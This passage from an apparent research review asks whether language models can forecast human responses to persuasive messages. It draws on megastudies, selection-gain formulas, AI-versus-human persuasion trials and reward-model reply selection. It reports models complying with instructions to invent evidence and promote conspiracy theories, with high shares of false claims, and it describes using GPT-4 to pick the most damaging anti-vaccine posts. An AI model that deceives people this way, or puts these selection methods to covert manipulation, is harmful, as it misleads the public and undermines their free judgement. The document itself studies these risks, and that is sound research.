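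Agreement about significance also has to be compared with a baseline. In the 70-experiment archive, 93 of the 156 human results were not significant, so always predicting "not significant" would be right 60% of the time. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions matched the human results on significance in either 91 or 110 comparisons, depending on how they calculated the uncertainty in the predictions. The first figure is slightly worse than the baseline and the second is moderately better.

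Cui and colleagues found significantly lower success on studies of race, gender and ethics. Hullman and colleagues put the rates at 42% for these sensitive topics and 77% for other studies. A good overall score could therefore hide poor performance on subjects that are common in political propaganda.

### Ranking messages and improving human studies

Defenders of simulations often accept these problems but argue that a flawed simulator can still be useful. Some argue that it can rank messages correctly even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Li and Ji themselves suggest using simulated effects to screen ideas before a human study.

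Rankings from language models still have to be tested. Hullman and colleagues expect them to be coarser than they look, and say that only comparison with human results can show by how much. In one example they cite, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. A persuader with forty similar drafts would mostly be comparing small differences. The relevant test is whether the drafts that the simulator ranks highest do better with real people than drafts chosen at random or by an experienced campaigner.

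The other argument is that simulated answers can make a human study more precise, through the prediction-powered inference described earlier. In its current form, the corrected estimate is

*H* − λ(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

where *H* is the effect among real people, *S*₁ is the effect in simulations of those same people, and *S*₂ is the effect in a much larger simulated sample. In the earlier example, *H* was 3 points, *S*₁ was 6 and *S*₂ was 7. With λ = 1 the estimate is 4 points, as before, and with λ = 0 it is just the human result. The method sets λ according to how well the simulations track individual people, so a useless simulator gets almost no weight and does little harm.

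The benefit depends on the correlation *r* between people's real and simulated answers. With a very large simulated sample, the study becomes as precise as one with 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many people. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for digital twins on unfamiliar questions, which is equivalent to adding only 4% more participants. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample.

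Actual gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. A simulator could rank messages well and still add little here, because this method relies on predicting how individuals differ.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the approach to randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but measure outcomes for only some. Under stated conditions on the design, their estimates of the average effect are unbiased even in small samples. They also provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions.

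Leaked results can undermine this use too. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) explains that its estimates are unbiased only if the predictions don't depend on which group each person was in. If a model had seen the outcomes, its predictions could depend on the group, because the outcomes partly reflect the treatment. This isn't a concern for an untested message, and a persuader could use the method to get slightly more precise estimates from each human trial.

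### Checklist for an accuracy claim

- **Target:** Did the test measure treatment effects, on the outcome that matters for the intended use? Realistic survey answers are not a substitute.
- **Zero reference:** How well would a forecast of no effect have scored on the same studies?
- **Message removed:** How much does accuracy fall when the model no longer sees the message?
- **Recall:** Could the model have seen the results, including early drafts, talks and pilot findings?
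- **Settings:** How many models and prompts did the researchers try, and did they test the chosen one on new data?
- **False positives:** How often does the model predict an effect for messages that have none?
- **Ranking:** If the aim is to choose among similar messages, does the model rank them correctly within a single study?
- **Human noise:** Was the human experiment large enough to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one?

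## Calculating what a forecast adds to persuasion

A persuader who knows how accurately a model ranks messages, and how much the messages differ in effectiveness, can calculate the benefit of using the one it ranks highest. A mediocre ranking of messages that differ greatly can help more than a good ranking of messages that all work about equally well.

### The gain from using the top-ranked message

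Suppose the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of σ points, and the forecasts have an adjusted correlation of ρ with those effects. The adjusted correlation is the right one to use because the persuader gains from a message's true effect, not from a noisy experimental measurement of it.

If a message's forecast is *z* standard deviations above the average forecast, its true effect is, on average, ρ × σ × *z* points above the average effect. A message forecast to be two standard deviations better than average is that much better if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, it is typically only one standard deviation better, and the rest of its apparent advantage is forecast error.

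The persuader picks the highest of *n* forecasts. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the highest is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over choosing a message at random is therefore

gain = ρ × σ × *m*.

The table shows the gain in percentage points when σ is 1 point.

| Messages | *m* | Gain at ρ = 0.33 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 | Gain with perfect knowledge |
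|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.07 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

With 100 messages, the gain is about 1.5 points at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.8 points at 0.33. These correlations are plausible for GPT-4 in survey and field megastudies respectively, where the measured values were 0.47 and 0.27 before any correction for sampling noise. Each additional message adds less than the one before, so at a correlation of 0.6, going from 100 to 1,000 messages adds only 0.44 points.

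These gains are relative to choosing at random, which few persuaders do. If a campaign's staff can already rank the 100 drafts with a correlation of 0.4, a model with a correlation of 0.6 adds 0.5 points rather than 1.5. In the megastudies, GPT-4 did about as well as pooled expert forecasters, so a campaign that already had such a panel would gain little by replacing it with GPT-4. Most campaigns don't have such a panel, especially when they need a message within an hour.

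### What the same ranking would cost with people

A campaign can also rank its drafts by testing them. Suppose *k* people read each message and then answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, so chance adds a variance of 2,500/*k* to each message's result. The correlation between measured and true effects is then σ/√(σ² + 2,500/*k*). Error in the control group's average doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every measured effect equally.

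Setting this correlation equal to the model's and solving for *k* gives the number of people the campaign would need per message to match the forecast:

*k* = (2,500/σ²) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

When σ is 1 point, the campaign would need about 1,400 people per message at a correlation of 0.6 and 305 at a correlation of 0.33. For 100 messages, it would need about 140,000 or 30,500 people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing political advertisements at $2.50 per person, based on what practitioners told the researchers. At that price, testing the 100 messages would cost about $350,000 at the higher correlation and $76,000 at the lower one.

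A language model can produce the ranking for a small fraction of that cost, and without telling tens of thousands of strangers what the campaign is considering. Secrecy is a minor convenience for a legitimate campaign, but it matters much more to someone spreading false health claims, because a survey company might refuse to run the test and any participant could report it. The lower cost and the secrecy may therefore increase the danger more than the extra point or so of effect does.

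The comparison somewhat understates how efficient human testing can be. Researchers can ask people about their politics before showing them the message and adjust for the answers. If those answers explain three-quarters of the variation in the outcome, the campaign needs only a quarter as many people, or about 350 per message instead of 1,400.

Combining a forecast with a test can also produce a larger gain than either alone. Suppose a campaign spends $35,000 to test 10 of its 100 drafts on 14,000 people, 1,400 per draft, and then uses the winner. If it picks the 10 at random, its expected gain is 0.9 points. If it picks the 10 that a model with a correlation of 0.6 ranks highest, the expected gain is about 1.7 points. That is nearly double the gain from testing random drafts, but only slightly more than the 1.5 points expected from the forecast alone.

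### How much real advertisements differ

The formula requires a realistic value for σ, which is hard to find because campaigns rarely publish their experiments. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues had access to a complete archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for American campaigns. Its 146 survey experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections tested 617 video advertisements on about 500,000 people. All the advertisements supported Democrats or opposed Republicans. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

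The researchers separated the true variation between advertisements from chance variation. The table shows their estimates for stated vote choice, in points on a 100-point scale, and the gains the formula would give for 100 advertisements. "Downballot" races are for offices below the presidency.

| Elections | Average effect | SD of true effects | Gain at ρ = 0.33 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
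| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 2.14 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The worked example's SD of 1 point is therefore within the range for real advertisements, but about three times too high for a presidential race, where most voters already know the candidates. The estimates are also uncertain. For the 2020 downballot races, the 95% confidence interval for the SD runs from 0 to 0.85, so choosing the better advertisements may have gained almost nothing.

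The relative gains are large. If a campaign chose from 100 candidates using forecasts that had a correlation of 0.6 with the advertisements' actual effects, the chosen presidential advertisement would be 60% more effective than a random one, and the chosen 2018 advertisement would be 94% more effective. These figures overstate the gain for video, because no campaign produces 100 finished advertisements at $15,000 each, but drafting 100 text messages costs almost nothing.

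Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues also simulated what testing is worth to a campaign that would pay $200 per extra vote without it. With a budget of $5 million, which would buy 25,000 votes at that price, the best use of experiments added 15,197 votes. With $1 million, which would buy 5,000, it added 1,581. The richer campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford more advertisements and larger tests. Cheap forecasts could narrow that gap by giving small campaigns and small propaganda operations some of the gains from testing that only well-funded ones can buy today.

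It is less clear whether a model could rank these advertisements at all. Research assistants coded each one for features such as tone, messenger and the emotions it tried to arouse. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Explaining 39% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6, but the researchers fitted those patterns after seeing the results. Features that predicted success in one election usually failed to do so in the next. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a statistically significant result in the same direction each time. In that comparison, pushier advertisements did more to improve people's view of the candidate, though not their vote choice.

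That is a warning for any forecaster that relies on past campaigns, as a language model must to some extent. But a model can use the whole script and take account of the candidate and the opponent, which a list of coded features can't. Its accuracy on new advertisements still has to be tested.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that forecasts and true effects follow bell curves and that ρ is the same for every set of messages. Either assumption can fail, which usually reduces the gain.

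Similar drafts are a particular problem when one model writes them all. Suppose the typical forecast error stays the same but the SD of the true effects falls from 1 point to 0.5. This halves the possible gain and also lowers the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.6 to 0.35, so the gain from 100 drafts drops from 1.5 points to 0.44.

A single large error can also remove most of the gain from choosing the draft with the highest forecast. If the model overrates one of the 100 drafts by five standard deviations, perhaps because it contains a phrase that real readers ignore, the correlation across all 100 falls only from 0.60 to about 0.54. But the persuader will almost always choose that draft, so the expected gain is close to zero. Because a correlation mostly reflects ordinary messages, it can hide errors in the few extreme forecasts that determine the choice.

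The draft with the highest forecast is usually one that the model has overrated, even when the model's errors are random. If each forecast is the true effect plus random error, and forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with true effects, the best of 100 forecasts will be about 4.2 points above average, but that draft's true effect will be only 1.5 points above average. The gap grows with the number of drafts. With 10,000, the highest forecast is 6.4 points above average and the draft's true advantage is 2.3 points. A persuader who repeatedly rewrites a message to raise its forecast may do even worse, by finding wording that raises the forecast without making the message more persuasive to people.

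Effects also shrink outside the survey. To estimate votes gained, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues assumed that an advertisement's effect in a real campaign is about 100 times smaller than the effect a survey measures immediately after people see it. If differences between advertisements shrink by the same proportion, a gain of 1.5 points in a survey becomes 0.015 points, or about 150 votes for every million people reached. That could decide a very close election, but it is far too small to control how the public votes.

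Nobody has properly tested whether the effects of different advertisements shrink by the same proportion over time. If one message had a large effect that lasted ten minutes and another had a modest effect that lasted a month, choosing between them based on a forecast of immediate effects would favour the wrong one. Some evidence is reassuring. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had retested policy advertisements after six months, and found that those that did better the first time also tended to do better the second.

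### Ranking posts that discourage vaccination

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on harmful selection in their preprint on the archive of 70 survey experiments. They had GPT-4 predict how existing social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines would affect people's intention to get vaccinated. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the effects measured in people. The five posts that GPT-4 ranked as most harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

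GPT-4's forecasts determined which five posts to examine, so the 2.77 points is not inflated as it would be if the researchers had picked the posts with the worst measured effects. It is still an average over only five posts, and it measures intentions, not vaccinations. To find the gain from ranking, we would have to subtract from it the effect of five posts chosen at random, or of five chosen by someone experienced in spreading such material. If the collection ranged from reassuring posts to alarming ones, part of the correlation would come from telling those apart, which almost anyone can do.

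The preprint also adjusts GPT-4's correlation for noise in the measured effects, which raises it from 0.49 to 0.96. An adjustment that large implies that noise made up roughly 74% of the variation in those effects, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored only about 0.51. The adjusted figure suggests that GPT-4 ranked the posts almost perfectly, but it is very sensitive to the noise estimate. If noise really made up 65% of the variation, the adjusted correlation would be 0.83.

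The observed correlation is uncertain too. With a hundred posts, for instance, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.63. Dividing both ends by 0.51 gives a range from 0.64 to 1.23, though a correlation can't exceed 1. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could rank these posts much better than chance, but the 0.96 estimate is too uncertain to use in the selection formula.

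The version published in *Nature* keeps this test. Bickley points out that it implies a safety risk, because a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages may still help someone pick the most damaging existing ones. GPT-4 did this without being trained to, on material that anyone could collect.

### From a simulated audience to a real one

A persuader might do more than predict the effects of existing posts. The full process is to generate many messages, use a simulated audience to choose one, and send it to real people.

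*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023) tested an early version of this approach. A language model first explores different kinds of advice for a situation, then uses that advice to write many candidate messages, and finally simulates how the audience would react to each. The chosen messages outperformed those GPT-4 wrote by reasoning through the task, and the simulated judgements agreed closely with human ratings in a variety of scenarios. This suggests that simulating an audience can help identify better messages. But a rater's opinion of a message doesn't measure its treatment effect, because people can admire an argument without changing their minds.

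*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar limitation. In one of its human studies, people liked or disliked AI-generated social media captions and explained why. The researchers then asked models to predict whether each person's opinion had become more positive, more negative or neither. They found that their automated measures of persuasiveness were fairly consistent with the human studies. This kind of agreement supports using a model to weed out poor captions, but provides little evidence of how much the best one would change behaviour.

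A successful AI-written message doesn't show that prediction helped. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people advertisements made by a language model and by human professionals, and people preferred the model's 59.1% of the time. The researchers didn't use a simulated audience to choose the advertisements, so the model's advantage came from producing better ones. This raises the average effect of the candidates, whereas selection adds only the gain above that average.

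To measure the value of selection separately, researchers would need one model to write all the drafts, then randomly assign people to see either the draft with the highest forecast or a randomly chosen one. Detecting a 1.5-point difference on an evenly split yes-or-no question would take about 17,400 people in each group, and detecting 0.8 points would take about 61,000. They would also have to repeat the comparison on many topics, because the selected draft might do better by chance on any one of them.

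## Testing whether AI persuasion depends on predicting people

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how persuasive a model already is and involve no forecasts of how people will respond. Researchers tell the model which position to argue for, let it talk with participants for a few minutes, and compare their opinions with those of a control group. In a few of these experiments, the researchers also gave the model a way to predict people's responses, or information about the participants, and measured how much this increased its persuasiveness.

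### From rough parity to a clear lead

Early comparisons found AI about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. But results varied widely between studies. Of the 12 comparisons, five used weak models (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5), and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

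Later in 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested conversations during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of about 10 points towards a less favoured candidate among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. According to PsyPost, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later.

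Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

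| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, their effect was only about 1 point larger, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

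In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6p, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the two effects is estimated more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

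These effects mostly faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Holding the AI to human speed

The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of it to about the debaters' speed and message length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.7 to 1.6 points).

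The limits also reduced fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

Extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiment, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, which is about 0.17 points per extra claim, or about 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubles.

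Limiting the AI's speed and length reduced the number of claims, but it also gave people longer to think between messages and made each message easier to read. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case, or more claims might make it more likely that the person sees one that matters to them.

If that last explanation is right, a persuader can make more claims instead of predicting which one will work. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a particular person. A conversation with 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including at least one that convinces them, and a conversation with 37 would have an 85% chance.

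### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), varied the AI itself. In these experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The table shows how many points each change added to the average effect on opinion, and how it changed the percentage of claims rated accurate.

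| Change | Added persuasion | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | |
| Instructions to provide information | +2.29 | −16 for one version of GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | |
| A later version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
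| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | +0.63 | |

The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably came from the additional training OpenAI gave the later one.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. This result doesn't show that the techniques work badly when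 people use them.

The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and other methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy may have been a side effect of making more claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

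### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

One of these methods built a forecast of human response into the persuader. The researchers had 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, and knew how much each person's opinion had changed. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. A model that scores replies this way is called a reward model.

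At each turn of a new conversation, message selection worked as follows. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

For two open Llama models, selection raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The smaller model improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore use this method to make a model much more persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect, so imitation was less useful than predicting what would work.

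The gain was smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies may have been too similar, which would leave less to gain from choosing among them. They also limited the reward model to choosing among replies that used the same persuasion strategy. Letting it choose among strategies might have produced a larger gain.

Making more claims explains only part of the Llama models' improvement. Selection added an average of 1.15 claims to their conversations. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so 1.15 claims would account for only 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. An extra claim may add more persuasion in conversations that contain few claims. If the Llama models started from the overall average of 5.6 claims, and each doubling added 2.6 points as in the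 later experiment, the extra claims would account for about 0.7 points, which is still less than a third of the gain.

That doesn't prove that the reward model had learned what persuades people. Llama's drafts probably included some confused or irrelevant replies, which any competent judge would have rejected. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed another group in which a model chose the clearest and best-written reply without predicting its effect on opinion.

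Few persuaders have tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the 2026 experiments, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because they could be used to train persuasive models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models in artificial environments built from existing records of people persuading each other. Even small models improved there, but researchers need to confirm such gains in new conversations with people.

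### The small benefit of knowing the individual

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest was to tell the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Another used a reward model that also had details such as age, gender and political ideology. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

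This result fits the evidence that language models are poor at predicting how a message's effect differs between people. The researchers interpret it as a sign that most people respond to the same arguments in much the same way, which would also explain it. If they are right, even a perfect digital twin would help little in choosing arguments.

But the comparison measures only the value of extra personal information, because even without personalisation the model could read everything the participant wrote during the conversation. If someone says they oppose a tax because their heating bills are too high, the model can respond to that concern without a profile.

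Comparing a conversation with a fixed message gives some idea of how much this responsiveness might add to persuasion. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. These differences probably overstate the effect of responsiveness, because a conversation also contains more text and holds people's attention for longer. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage over a generic message for either interactive persuasion or messages tailored to the recipient.

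The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and that having this information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. These figures appear to be the same result, because a 64.4% chance means odds of 1.81 to 1. The comparison was with human persuaders who had no personal information, so the increase combines the effects of using GPT-4 and of personalisation.

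Akbulut and colleagues call the findings on personalisation conflicting. They cite a 2024 study in which AI-written appeals tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The *Science* estimate deserves the most weight for political conversations because its experiments were by far the largest and compared versions of the same AI. Tailoring may still matter more in advertising, or when the persuader has much more revealing information than a person's age and politics.

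### How people respond to an AI persuader

People vary in how easily an AI can persuade them, but the usual demographic details may not show who is most susceptible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Among the most persuadable quarter of participants, belief in a theory differed by 39.1 points between those who heard the case for it and those who heard the case against it. The difference was 17.5 points among the least persuadable.

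People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Age, race, religiosity and political identity were not reliably related to how easily people were persuaded. A persuader who knew how much people trusted AI might therefore choose a more persuadable audience without being any better at choosing an argument for each person.

People may also defend their opinions less when they think they are talking to an AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model tried to change participants' minds about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

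In pilot studies, people had described AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought its opinions were fixed in advance. Tomaino thinks arguing with it therefore seemed pointless to them. If so, some of AI's persuasive power doesn't depend on predicting anyone's response. This probably doesn't explain much of the AI's lead over debaters, because participants in the debater experiments weren't told whom they were talking to, although some may have guessed.

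Believing that a persuader is an AI doesn't always make people easier to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when it tried to correct misconceptions about economics if people thought it was politically biased.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

In the conspiracy experiments, each participant chose a theory they were unsure about. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The ordinary version promoted conspiracies just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

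In a later experiment, the researchers tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, but told them they could invent evidence. These were the results when the instructions were to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it complied | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
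| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterwards. Among the models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims was at least as persuasive as the others. An AI can mislead people with a selection of true facts, so checking each claim separately won't catch every misleading argument.

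Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but made little difference when it argued against them. The drop was partly due to conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory. Even when it complied, its effect was only 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made its case for the conspiracy much weaker but hardly changed the number of claims it made. Averaged across both sides of the argument, it made about 12 substantive claims per conversation with the instruction and about 13 without it. This is evidence that the content of the claims matters as well as their number.

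Other findings are more reassuring. In the first experiment, after the AI had promoted a theory, it held a second conversation to correct its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments in favour made them only slightly more willing, if at all. The researchers used mock posts because they didn't want participants to publish conspiracy theories.

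A model may also mislead people even when told to be truthful. Discussing the election experiments, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" if a model has more information about one side than the other (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

### Changing opinions and changing actions

The evidence that more information makes AI more persuasive comes mainly from studies of opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether this effect also applies to actions. They had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, and counted a signature only if the person completed the form with their name and email address. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

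The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, these correlations are very uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

Comparing the strategies directly gives stronger evidence. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had.

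A model trained to predict changes in opinion could therefore choose the wrong replies for a persuader who wants action. The most useful personal information might be whether someone already agrees, because that would indicate whether to offer an argument or ask them to act. Facts can still encourage action if they are about the action itself. In the later donation experiment, the AI that outperformed canvassers had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

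### Does the number of claims matter, or the choice?

AI may be persuasive because it can supply many claims quickly, which requires little knowledge of its audience. Another plausible explanation is that it has learned in training what tends to persuade people and chooses its claims accordingly, which it could do without knowing anything about a particular person.

The tie at human speed supports the first explanation. If the AI were much better than people at choosing what to say, it should have kept some of its lead when its messages were the same length as theirs. It didn't, even though its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7.

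But the tie is also some evidence for the second. The coached debaters had done about 16 hours of paid research and held about 25 practice conversations. The AI was about as persuasive as they were with messages of similar length, so it must have chosen its claims about as well. The reward model's gain and the weaker effect of truthful arguments for conspiracies also suggest that the choice of claims matters.

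Good choices and volume probably both matter. Good choices make the AI about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert, and volume makes it more persuasive than the expert. Explicitly predicting the average person's response can increase persuasion further, although the measured gain for commercial models is under 1 point. Predicting how a particular individual differs from the average has added even less.

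An experiment could separate these effects by controlling what the AI says. For each issue, researchers would prepare a large set of accurate claims, then randomly vary how many the AI uses and how it chooses them. They would keep speed and total length the same in every group.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| 24 randomly chosen claims or 12 | The number of claims matters |
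| Claims with the highest predicted average effect or the clearest claims | Predicting people's general response helps |
| Claims chosen for this person or for a different participant | Predicting this individual's response helps |

In the last comparison, people in one group get claims tailored to them, while people in the other get claims tailored just as closely to someone else, so any difference between the groups comes from knowledge of the individual.

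The comparisons would need very different sample sizes. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for what people thought beforehand. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a 0.43-point difference, the average gain from personalisation, would take about 34,000.

Researchers could start more cheaply by repeating the reward-model experiment with replies of equal length and the same number of claims. They could compare the reply predicted to have the largest effect with the one a separate model judged clearest. They should measure an action as well as an opinion, since the reply that works best for changing opinions may not work best for changing actions.

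## Judging which manipulation scenarios the evidence supports

Researchers who measure AI persuasion usually pay people to join the conversation. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to get people's attention first, and any effect has to last until they vote, buy or decide. So the danger that better forecasts add depends on whether messages get attention and have lasting effects, as well as on how well a model ranks them.

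### From a goal to a lasting effect

We can break a manipulation attempt into six steps and ask what prediction adds to each.

| Step | What prediction can add |
|---|---|
| An actor has a goal | Nothing directly, though cheap testing may attract actors who couldn't afford it before |
| The actor predicts what will work | A ranking of the options without a trial on people |
| The actor produces a message | A reason to choose one draft over another, if the drafts differ |
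| An audience pays attention | A better headline or opening line, but no access to people who aren't looking |
| The effect lasts | Very little, because few experiments measure effects months later |
| The actor gets feedback | Fewer real trials, which helps most when trials are expensive or risky |

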